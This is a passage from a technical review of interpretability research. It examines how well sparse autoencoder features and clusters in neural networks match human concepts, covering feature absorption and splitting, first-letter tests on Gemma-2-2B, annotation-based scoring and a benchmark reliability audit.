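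The researchers used the same data to measure how often the two directions of matching disagree. They chose the best unit for each concept, then checked which concept best fitted that unit. For concepts whose region in the lattice contained another whole concept, the best fit was a different concept 83% of the time in standard autoencoders and 80% in Top-K ones. For concepts that lay inside another's region and contained no other concept, it was different less than 5% of the time. This suggests that broad concepts are most at risk of a wrong label.

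### Feature splitting

A larger autoencoder trained on the same activations often has several features for parts of a broad concept where a smaller one has a single feature for the whole concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple case in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One feature fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and another on tokens that start with a capital "L".

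They detect splitting by training a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. For the letter L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01 each. A split like this does little harm, because both parts are easy to recognise and recombine.

Other splits are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues took a letter's region in an autoencoder with about 4,000 features and looked for its pieces in an autoencoder with about 65,000. They typically found 579 features that had at least half of their tokens in that region, but together these features covered only 75% of it.

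A split need not reveal a finer concept in the model, because the loss can favour splitting even when there is no finer concept to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data drawn from two round clouds of points, so there were only two things to find. A randomly constructed autoencoder with 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best one with two features, over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

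### Why training favours a silent parent

Feature absorption is a bigger problem, because a feature that seems to represent a general concept fails to fire on some examples of that concept. Chanin and colleagues show that the sparsity penalty can cause this whenever one concept is a special case of another.

Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for the word "short". Suppose they have length 1 and are at right angles. Since "short" starts with S, its activation is w₁ + w₂. The activations for other S words contain w₁ but not w₂.

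An autoencoder with a separate feature for each concept rebuilds w₁ + w₂ by setting both features to 1. The sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the features' values, which is 2λ here. The autoencoder could instead have a merged feature for "short" that adds both directions at once, and leave the S feature off. Many autoencoders fix the length of each feature's direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making directions longer and values smaller. The merged direction is then (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and the feature needs a value of √2 to rebuild the activation. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

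Training can move from the first solution to the second gradually. Chanin and colleagues use a number δ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption:

| | Fires in response to | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent feature ("starts with S") | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Child feature ("short") | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

On the input w₁ + w₂, the parent has the value 1 − δ and the child has the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁), which equals w₁ + w₂ for every δ. The penalty is the sum of the two values, 2 − δ, so it falls from 2 to 1 as δ goes from 0 to 1. (Here the child's direction grows longer as δ increases. If its length is fixed at 1, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41.) On other S words, the parent still has the value 1 and nothing changes. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, and when absorption is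 complete, at δ = 1, the S feature has the value 0 on "short".

As Shi and colleagues point out, this result covers only one family of solutions under idealised conditions, and does not prove that the best autoencoder absorbs. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained small autoencoders on artificial activations built from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When one direction (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present. Absorption was weaker when 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The parent's feature then still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared in Top-K autoencoders. These have no penalty on the features' values, but merging two features frees one of the k places for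 active features.

### Finding absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption with a spelling task. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few example words and their first letters, followed by a new word. They recorded the activation at the new word and ran it through Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the model.

In one of these, a feature fired on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, another feature fired, one that responds to variants of "short". Its direction pointed only about a fifth as strongly towards "starts with S" as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of that direction to the activation. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the answer, while removing any other feature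 made little difference. When the researchers first deleted only the "starts with S" part of its direction, removing the feature no longer had this effect. This is good evidence that the feature for "short" represents the word's first letter in place of the main feature.

To measure how common this is, they followed these steps for each letter:

1. Train a probe to recognise the letter from the activations.
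2. Find the feature, or the few split features, that best represent the letter.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those features are silent.
4. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's answer on these tokens.
5. Count a token as absorbed if one feature contributes far more than any other and its direction overlaps with the probe's.

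The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It reached an average of about 0.35 in the worst autoencoders, and tended to be higher in autoencoders with more features and fewer active at a time. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including some for two other language models. None of the letter features matched the probe's F1, and absorption explains only part of that gap.

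The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several features share the absorption or where the main feature fires weakly. It also depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand. It stops working from about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B because the model has by then copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, so removing a feature at the original word no longer has an effect.

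### Looking for 26 letters in 36 autoencoders

Zhang and colleagues used the same task to measure how often a letter has a matching feature. They recorded layer 12 activations for the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with an optional leading space. They used 36 autoencoders, half standard and half Top-K. Each had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with an average of 18 to 694 active per token, depending on the autoencoder.

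The exact lattice was too strict for these data because real features miss some tokens, and the misses add up when many features must fire together. So the researchers matched each letter with the smallest feature that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. They called the match close if at least 70% of the tokens on which the feature fires start with the letter.

Only 5% of the 936 pairs of an autoencoder and a letter had a close match (9% for Top-K autoencoders and 2% for standard ones). The most common result, in 55% of cases, was a feature that fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total as the letter has, which gives a precision of about 0.36 and an F1 of about 0.52. In the remaining cases, the feature also covered another letter, or no usable feature existed. Choosing the feature with the highest F1 instead of the smallest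 feature also gave close matches in only 5% of cases, so the selection rule does not explain the low rate.

Geometry does not seem to be the obstacle either. A probe, which also draws flat boundaries, identified the first letter with 96% accuracy, so the letters come close to meeting the condition for separation by one feature each. The activations contained the information, but training had placed the autoencoders' feature boundaries elsewhere. Combining features did not help much. In five autoencoders studied in more detail, intersecting the main letter feature with up to four others raised the average F1 by between 0.01 and 0.11.

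### "The letter near the start"

These larger regions include tokens that contain the letter but don't start with it. For example, the feature for b also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". A letter's feature fired on 25–90% of the tokens with that letter in second place, depending on the letter, but on only 3–27% of the tokens with it in neither of the first two places. The researchers conclude that the autoencoders learned something like "the letter near the start" instead of "starts with the letter".

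This label is better but still not good. In "getBean", the b is the fourth letter, though it does begin a word inside the token. The researchers also tried "among the first two letters", "among the first three letters", "anywhere in the token" and a rule written by the language model Claude Haiku 5.5. None scored above an F1 of about 0.65 on the whole vocabulary. The researchers thought of several of these tests only after seeing their first results, so the exact description deserves less confidence than the finding that the features are too broad.

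Testing only on a sample of held-out tokens would have hidden the problem. One rule for the b feature scored 0.93 on such a sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, whereas most tokens in the vocabulary lie outside the feature's region. Suppose a rule accepts 90% of the tokens inside a region and 7% of those outside. On a sample with equal numbers of both, its F1 is 0.91. If the region makes up only 5% of the vocabulary, the wrongly accepted tokens outnumber the correctly accepted ones, and F1 falls to 0.56.

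Many of the tokens that a letter's feature misses are foreign words, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". The probe does badly on the missed tokens too, and the model seems to represent their first letter only weakly. The feature may therefore describe the model correctly even where it doesn't match the token's spelling.

### Hierarchies that people expect and hierarchies that features form

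Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". If features copied human concepts, the region for "st" would lie inside the region for "s". Zhang and colleagues tested 1,614 such pairs in each of the 36 autoencoders, 58,104 in all:

| Result for a narrow and a broad concept | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The narrow concept's region lies inside the broad one's | 0.8% |
| Both concepts have the same region | 39% |
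| Neither region contains the other | 29% |
| No usable feature for the broad concept | 30% |

The few remaining pairs were nested the wrong way round. The 0.8% figure makes the features look worse than they are, since the broad feature usually did fire on most of the narrow concept's tokens. The autoencoder lacked a second, narrower feature inside the broad one. In the 39% of pairs that shared a region, it had no more specific feature.

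The 29% are a more interesting failure. Tokens that start with "tw" lie in the region for t, but also in the region for w, because w is near the start. In one autoencoder the w region was the smaller of the two, so "tw" was placed under w instead of t. Two-letter beginnings were placed under another letter 27% of the time, compared with only 1.4% for random subsets of a letter's tokens. The features have a structure of their own, in which "tw" belongs under both t and w.

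The derivation of absorption assumes that the child lies entirely inside the parent, as "short" lies inside "starts with S", but an absorbing feature can also cut across the parent category. In one Top-K autoencoder, the main feature for s missed 682 test tokens that start with s, and a single other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature fires on tokens containing "st" anywhere, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with s. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features, and none lay inside the parent feature's region, partly because the definition requires an absorbing feature to fire where the parent does not. But the definition does not require absorbing features to fire on tokens that don't start with the letter, and about half of their tokens did not.

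How the features relate to one another also depends on how many can be active at once. In Top-K autoencoders with about 65,000 features, when the limit was 40 active features, the parent feature fired 41% of the times that a child feature did. This rose to 91% with a limit of 160 and 99% with a limit of 640. But at the highest limit, the main feature for a letter fired on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine different letters. The same pair of concepts can therefore show absorption, a neat hierarchy or a polysemantic parent, depending on the limit the researcher sets before training.

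The results were better when the researchers started from the features. For each feature, they found the smallest other feature that covered at least 70% of its tokens. For example, features for Reuters and for CNN both lay under a feature for news media. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a rule for each member of a pair, and the researchers checked on new tokens whether the rules described a kind and a broader category. Of 40 sampled pairs whose upper feature fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% passed. None passed when the researchers replaced the upper feature with another of the same size.

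Most pairs are not like this, however. About 87% of the lower features lay under a very broad one, and when the upper feature fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of pairs passed. *Tree SAE* (2026) makes the same point about methods that treat one feature as the parent of another if the first fires whenever the second does. This condition is necessary for a real hierarchy but not sufficient, because a feature that fires very often will meet it for many others, whatever they mean.

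The comparison is not quite fair, because a language model can write a description for almost any set of tokens, whereas an autoencoder has only the features it was trained with. This may partly explain why the model's categories seem to make sense in human terms while ours seem to make no sense in the model's. The overlaps between features show how much it helps to be able to write new descriptions. Among 120 pairs of features that often fired together, a short rule described the overlap well in 31% of cases, although the overlap was almost never a feature in its own right. One feature for ancient names and another for words meaning "outdated" overlapped in words about ancient times. The language model could not describe a pattern in six of the overlaps, including one from a pair that fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

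### Beyond spelling

First letters make a good test because nobody disputes the labels and the nesting is exact. Careless annotators or a vague concept therefore cannot explain why only 5% of letters have a close match. The task also shows that a feature can look right on its top examples and have an F1 of 0.81, yet miss a common word like "short".

It is less clear what the 5% implies for a concept such as "legal text" or "sarcasm". Language models read whole tokens and have to learn their spelling indirectly, so a first letter may be a less natural category for them than an animal or a profession. If so, richer concepts would be easier to match. But richer concepts also have blurred boundaries and depend on context, while this test used single tokens in one kind of prompt and could only reveal features that respond to the tokens themselves. The argument for absorption does not depend on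 spelling, but researchers would have to test each kind of concept to find out how often absorption affects it.

The little evidence available suggests that categories based on meaning have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues included 16 word lists, such as weekdays and months, and compared them with broader groups, such as time. The lists often had features of their own, and 12% of the list-group pairs were properly nested, far more than for spelling. But in 60% of pairs neither region contained the other, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same groups.

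Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, a separate study, examined families of nouns such as fruit with its members apple, banana and pear. They use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one feature for the family replaces the features for its members. Suppose that k members of a family are present at once, that each differs from the shared family direction by a component of length α, and that every active feature costs λ regardless of its value. Separate features rebuild the activation perfectly at a cost of λk. A single family feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

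λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and 0.33 for four. A shared feature becomes worthwhile sooner when more members appear together and when they are more alike.

They tested this on noun families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-160m. For each family, they compared how well the autoencoder's directions matched the shared direction with how well those directions matched the individual members. On families they had set aside for the final test, the difference followed the order the formula predicts, with rank correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 after allowing for family size. Randomly assembled families did not produce such correlations.

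This supports the idea that the balance between sparsity and accuracy shapes categories of meaning as well as spelling. But the researchers chose this measure only after finding that their planned one, which looked at individual prompts, depended mostly on family size. The measure also compares directions without checking which words a feature fires on. Adding a member's direction to the activations changed the model's output as much as adding the family's direction did, so the experiment cannot show that one particular feature is the model's concept of fruit.

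## Tests against categories that people have annotated

A token's first letter is clear from its spelling, but for most concepts, someone has to look at each photo or sentence and record what is in it. With enough of these annotations, researchers can test many discovered categories at once, but every score depends on which categories the annotators wrote down.

### Scoring clusters against class labels

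Clusters come with numbers instead of names, so a scorer must first decide which cluster goes with which class. The usual measure, clustering accuracy, pairs each cluster with a different class and uses the pairing that gives the highest score:

accuracy = (items whose cluster is paired with their class) / (all items)

Picking the best class for one cluster at a time can produce a poor overall match. Suppose cluster A holds 50 dogs and 45 cats, and cluster B holds 40 dogs and 5 cats. Dogs are the best match for A, but pairing them leaves B with cats, and only 55 of the 140 animals then fit their cluster's class. Pairing A with cats and B with dogs raises that to 85, an accuracy of 61%. Ten clusters can be paired with ten classes in 3.6 million ways, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

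Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4Cluster*, used this measure to compare 17 clustering methods. All of them worked on activations from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. Some of their results, in per cent:

| Images and classes | k-means | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ten kinds of object | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 73.5 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 narrow classes | 52.7 | 68.0 |
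| CIFAR-20, the same images in 20 broad classes | 48.6 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet-Dogs, dog breeds | 60.3 | 82.4 |
| DTD, textures | 50.9 | 60.0 |

Clusters can evidently come close to human classes when the classes are a few distinct kinds of object. They do much worse on textures. Merging the 100 narrow classes into 20 broad ones doesn't improve the match, even though it leaves fewer ways to be wrong. This suggests that the network's broad groups differ from the annotators'. The best method in every row also uses language, for example by comparing images with dictionary nouns, so some of the extra agreement comes from giving the algorithm human vocabulary.

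A low score can also mean that the clusters perfectly match a different set of human concepts. For example, suppose 100 objects are half red and half blue, with 25 cubes and 25 spheres in each colour, and people have annotated them by shape. An algorithm that separates the colours perfectly puts 25 cubes and 25 spheres in each cluster, so its accuracy is 50% whichever way we pair the clusters with the shapes. Sorting the objects by coin toss would score slightly higher, about 54% on average, because we use the better of the two pairings.

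Splitting has a similar effect. If the algorithm makes four clusters (red cubes, blue cubes, red spheres and blue spheres), no cluster mixes shapes. But only two of the four clusters can be matched to a shape, so the accuracy is again 50%.

### One collection, four taxonomies

Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, built the Clevr-4 image collection to expose this problem. Each image is a computer-drawn scene of one to ten objects that share a shape, a colour and a texture. Shape, colour, texture and number of objects are four separate taxonomies. Each has ten classes, chosen independently, so an image's class in one doesn't help predict its class in the others. The researchers ran k-means on the activations of ten trained networks and scored the clusters against each taxonomy, where chance is about 10%.

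| Network | Shape | Colour | Texture | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| CLIP | 78.7 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| MAE | 13.5 | 64.7 | 15.1 | 13.9 |

DINOv2 and MAE both learned from images without labels, but MAE learned by filling in hidden patches, which may be why its categories depended more on colour. DINOv2's categories would seem human if tested only on shape, and arbitrary if tested only on colour. Its activations may still contain information about colour despite the low colour score, because k-means groups activations by their largest differences, which here concern shape.

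A few labels can help an algorithm sort images by a different taxonomy. Vaze and colleagues trained a method called SimGCD with labels for some images from five of the ten classes, then used it to sort the rest, including images from the five classes without labels. Starting from DINOv2, it reached 87% on colour and 77% on texture. On the number of objects it reached only 51%, while a much smaller network trained from scratch reached 68%. The larger network's bias towards shape seems to have persisted through the extra training.

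Most later work lets people specify the taxonomy in words. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *ESMC*, found that when a model reads an image together with text, its hidden states at the text tokens are closely related to the image property that the text refers to. They cluster those states instead of the image's own. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to group the same images differently depending on the prompt, and beats the alternatives by more than 10% on properties such as colour and shape. These results show that a model can follow a human taxonomy on request, but not that it would form one unprompted.

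In *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) let a system choose the taxonomy. One model writes a caption for every image, and a second reads the captions, proposes criteria such as "activity" or "location", and sorts the images under each. In portraits from an image generator, the system found that chief executives tended to have short, dark hair, without being told to look for this. But every category comes from the captions, so this approach is unlikely to find one that has no name.

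The team also annotated two collections of real photographs with four taxonomies each. One of them, COCO-4c, has 64 activities, 19 locations, 20 moods and 6 times of day. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) gives the shortage of such collections, which are still rare, as one reason why few people work on the problem. Hu and colleagues still score each clustering against a single set of classes.

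### Scoring units by overlap

Features avoid part of the problem because one image can activate many of them, so a red cube can count towards both "red" and "cube". Scoring single units by their overlap with annotations goes back to *Network Dissection* by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017). They collected images in which people had outlined examples of more than 1,000 concepts, covering objects, parts, materials and textures. For each unit of an image network, they marked the places where its value was in its top 0.5% and computed the intersection over union between those places and the areas outlined for each concept. They counted the unit as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeded 0.04.

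That is a low threshold, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.08, although matching outlines is harder than matching whole images. To check the labels, the team showed people the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last layer examined, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, largely because the collection had too few words for simple colours and textures.

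They also tested whether single units match more concepts than other directions in activation space. Rotating the activations at random, which loses no information, cut the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. Training had therefore aligned some human concepts with individual units, which could not be predicted from the information in the activations alone.

### Matching several features to one attribute

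In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) extended overlap scoring to sparse autoencoders. They used bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as belly colour, and everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on activations from CLIP and DINOv2.

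Feature splitting means that the best single feature may cover only part of an attribute, so they let several features match it together. Simply taking the features with the highest individual scores tends to select near-duplicates. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, instead looks for features that fill the gaps:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the images with the attribute.
2. Cross off the images on which that feature fires.
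3. Choose the feature that best matches the attribute's remaining images.
4. Treat the attribute as detected wherever any chosen feature fires, and stop when another feature no longer raises the F1 of this combined detector.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have a striped breast. Feature A fires on 60 of them and 10 other birds, for an F1 of 0.71. Feature B fires on 55 striped birds, 50 of which A already covers, and 5 others, for an F1 of 0.69. Feature C fires on 30 striped birds that A misses and 10 others, for an F1 of 0.43. A and B have the highest individual scores, but together they reach at most 0.74. The method instead crosses the birds A covers off the list of striped birds, which leaves 40. C matches these with an F1 of 0.75 and B with 0.10, so the method chooses C. A and C together reach about 0.86.

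The team chose features by a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, since features added later can make up for low recall. They usually stopped at three features. When they allowed up to 20, half the bird attributes needed no more than five. How the features are chosen matters a great deal for larger groups. In one autoencoder with 256 features, choosing ten by their individual scores gave a match of 0.08 on everyday scenes, while the greedy method gave 0.34.

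These two figures are what remains after subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder. An autoencoder with random weights also has features, and some of them will overlap with striped breasts by luck. The more features it has, the better its luckiest ones do, and its scores rose steadily from 128 features to 4,096. Klotz and colleagues therefore define the adjusted score as

adjusted match = F1 with the trained autoencoder − F1 with an untrained one

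Even with the greedy method, every autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations scored well below a set of probes trained on the same activations. As with first letters, the activations held more information about the attributes than the features did.

The annotations caused some of the poor matches. The features chosen for "orange upperparts" fired most strongly on four orange birds, but three of them were orange underneath, so they were counted as errors. "Orange plumage" would have been a better label, but the list of attributes did not include it. For "purple underparts", which very few birds have, none of the four images with the strongest activation showed the attribute.

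### Changing one attribute in a photograph

A group of features can match "striped breast" by responding to a species that usually has one. Klotz and colleagues tested for this by making pairs of photographs that differ in a single attribute, using an image editor. In one pair, a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted while its pose and background stay the same. For everyday scenes, the editor only removes objects, because adding a car to a kitchen would look unrealistic. After checking the pairs, the team kept 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of scenes. They estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs may still be faulty.

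If the labels are right, the features for "spotted" should switch on after the edit and those for "plain" should switch off. For each pair, the response of a group of features is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if nothing changes. The perturbation score is

score = (average response for the added attribute) − (average response for the removed attribute)

Suppose that in 100 edits the "spotted" group switches on 40 times and off 5 times, an average of 0.35, and the "plain" group switches off 30 times and on 10 times, an average of −0.20. The score is then 0.55. A perfect score is 2, or 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero, whereas several popular measures of interpretability barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

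The match and the perturbation score often moved in different directions as autoencoders grew. For Top-K autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the adjusted match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, both scores improved up to roughly 512 to 1,024 features, and then the perturbation score declined for three of the four types. Across all the autoencoders tested on scenes, a better greedy match did not predict a better response to edits.

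The likely explanation is that a larger autoencoder has more specialised features, some of which correlate with an attribute without representing it. In a Top-K autoencoder with 2,048 features, the best feature for "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. This feature matches the annotation well because tennis photographs usually contain a ball. If the editor removes the ball, the court and the racket remain, and the feature may well stay active. Three features for three striped species could together match "striped breast", but painting stripes on a fourth species would activate none of them. Subtracting an untrained autoencoder's score doesn't correct for this, because it removes chance matches and not learned associations.

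The decline was much milder with DINOv2, and one type of autoencoder, which learns small sets of features nested inside larger ones, kept improving on bird images with DINOv2 up to the largest sizes. Groups of features matched to attributes that an edit left untouched still switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but the rate for birds makes the changed features in a single image weak evidence of what was edited.

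### The same word or the same meaning

Annotations of text raise a question that photographs don't: whether a feature responds to a word or to what the word means. Someone who finds that a neuron fires for both "river bank" and "savings bank" might call it polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that it might simply respond to the word "bank". They took 407 words with several meanings from a body of text in which people had marked the meaning of each word, and compared activations for four kinds of pair:

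| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and "guitar" |

In all nine language models tested, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. The effect size is this difference divided by the difference in average similarity between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. It was 0.45 for LLaMA-2-70B. In the small model GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the layers, as one would expect if the model processes the word first and its meaning later.

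They then looked at sparse autoencoder features that were active on these words, and counted a feature as blending two senses if its average values for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18% and 32% of active features blended senses in GPT-2, depending on the layer, and between 19% and 36% did in Pythia-410M, another small model. The shares were nearly the same for an autoencoder with four times as many features, so adding features did not separate the senses.

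Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that such features represent word forms, which is surely true of some. For those, the annotated sense "financial institution" would give a poor F1, while "the word bank" would give an excellent one. But the conclusion doesn't fit their main example, a GPT-2 feature that fires about equally for both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature this broad can't identify any of those words. It doesn't distinguish their senses because it responds to something else, perhaps grammar or position. The 18–36% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of these features that stand for a word.

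The distinction does affect the model's predictions, at least for neurons. When the researchers disabled the GPT-2 neurons that were selective for the second of a word's two senses, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on the others. Disabling the same number of neurons that did not distinguish the two senses changed perplexity by less than 0.2 on either set of sentences.

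### Comparing directions: concept cones

The tests so far compare which inputs activate a feature. Another test compares the feature's direction with one that a network has learned from annotations. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, get the annotation-based directions from concept bottleneck models. These models first predict annotated concepts, such as "striped wing", and then compute their answer from those predictions alone. Each concept has its own direction v in activation space.

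An autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding up feature directions with weights that are never negative. All the points it can reach in this way form a cone. Two directions at right angles in a plane, for example, reach everything in the quarter between them. If v lies in the cone, the autoencoder's features can be combined to give the human concept, and the match is more convincing if only a few are needed. The researchers look for weights α₁, α₂, … ≥ 0 that make this quantity small:

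‖v − (α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the feature directions, and λ again sets the penalty for using more of them. Coverage is the squared length of the rebuilt concept directions divided by that of the originals.

Coverage turned out to be misleading when used alone. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart reach every point in a plane, whatever they stand for, and random directions in a large space also spread out widely. The researchers compared trained autoencoders with random ones on two other measures as well. R² is the share of the variation in the annotated concepts' values that a linear formula can predict from all the features together. For F1, they assign each feature to its most similar concept and check whether the most active features and the most active concepts agree on each image. With activations from DINOv2, they found:

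| | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet photographs, random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Birds, trained | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Birds, random | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

Training clearly improves F1 and R², but a high R² may mean little, since random features reach 0.77 on the bird data. The trained autoencoders also have a low F1, partly because they represent many things nobody annotated. Rocchi and colleagues ask only that some of the features recover the annotated concepts, and they don't expect or want a complete match.

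Size had a similar effect to that in the photograph tests. As a Top-K autoencoder grew, coverage and R² improved, while F1 and the similarity of individual directions fell slightly. The best compromise was to have about twice as many features as the activation has numbers.

### Forcing features to fit an ontology

If features don't match a list of concepts by themselves, one can train them to. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNSAE*, reserve one feature, or slot, for each concept on a list and leave thousands of others free. They first train the autoencoder in the usual way, because binding the slots from the start proved unstable. Then they add three terms to the loss:

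- an alignment term, which is small when the right slot is the most active one
- a separation term, which penalises correlations between the slots and the free features
- an answer term, which is small when a separate small network can predict the answer to the question from the slots alone

The test used GPT-2 and questions about 1,000 invented people, covering six concepts that were relations such as birth date, university and employer. At layer 6, the slot matching the question's relation was the most active for every training question and for 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. An ordinary autoencoder spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features.

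The slots also affected the answers. When the researchers added the "university" direction while GPT-2 was answering a question about someone's birth date, it named the person's university instead. Such swaps produced exactly the right answer 85% of the time at the best strength, 54% at half that strength, and 23% at five times that strength. At the best strength, 75% of the wrong answers were still of the right kind, such as a different university. In a harder task with 20 relations and two-step questions, the slots worked about four times as often as an ordinary autoencoder's features.

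Forcing has several drawbacks. Someone must write the list of concepts and label examples of each one. The alignment term makes the slots compete, which suits questions about a single relation but not inputs that contain several concepts, such as a photograph of a dog on a beach. The 10,000 free features (100,000 in the harder task) still need names. Forcing may also make reconstruction less accurate, but it's unclear by how much. The reconstruction error was about 1,100 times higher at layer 6 than at layer 0, where the slots hardly worked. Activations at different layers differ in scale and complexity, so this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of forcing. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with an ordinary autoencoder at the same layer.

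A forced match is also weaker evidence about the model's own categories. A slot resembles a probe. Its success shows that the activations contain the information and that the model responds when someone adds the slot's direction. It doesn't show that the model would have grouped the questions this way without the list. The poor matches of unforced features are more informative about how the model groups questions on its own than a slot's perfect match.

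### Auditing the standard benchmark

Researchers usually compare autoencoders for language models with SAEBench, a collection of automatic tests, several of which rely on labelled text. David Chanin, who led the study of absorption, checked whether six of its measures are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that two of them should no longer be used to evaluate autoencoders:

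- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance where all the doctors are men. It switches off the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. It switches off the features that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.

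Both ideas are sensible, since a feature that matches "male" should affect judgements of gender and nothing else. To see how noisy the scores are, Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
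| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features off | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

With 50 features turned off, an autoencoder would have to score almost twice the average on targeted probe perturbation before we could distinguish it from an average one in a single run. Both failing measures use only two datasets.

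Besides being noisy, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained when 500 features were turned off, as though training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin then used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions to calculate how well an autoencoder had recovered those directions. The calculation uses the Hungarian algorithm again, this time to pair features with true directions. Across 35 trained autoencoders, targeted probe perturbation with 10 features off had almost no correlation with recovery of the true directions (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 features off, but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 off, a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the true directions scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the trained ones.

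The audit detects these failures better than it explains them. Chanin suspects that targeted probe perturbation is sensitive to how an autoencoder mixes the directions it has learned with those it lacks the capacity to learn. The proposed remedies for the benchmark as a whole are more datasets, more stable classifiers and a less random choice of features.

The most reliable measure was the probing test in the first row of the table. It trains a simple classifier on one or a few features to detect a labelled property, such as the language of a text, and averaging over its 113 datasets removes much of the noise. The test distinguished very different autoencoders but was less reliable at distinguishing variants of the same design. In the artificial setting, nearly every trained autoencoder scored more than 99% on single concepts in a similar test, even though the average similarity between their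 directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79.

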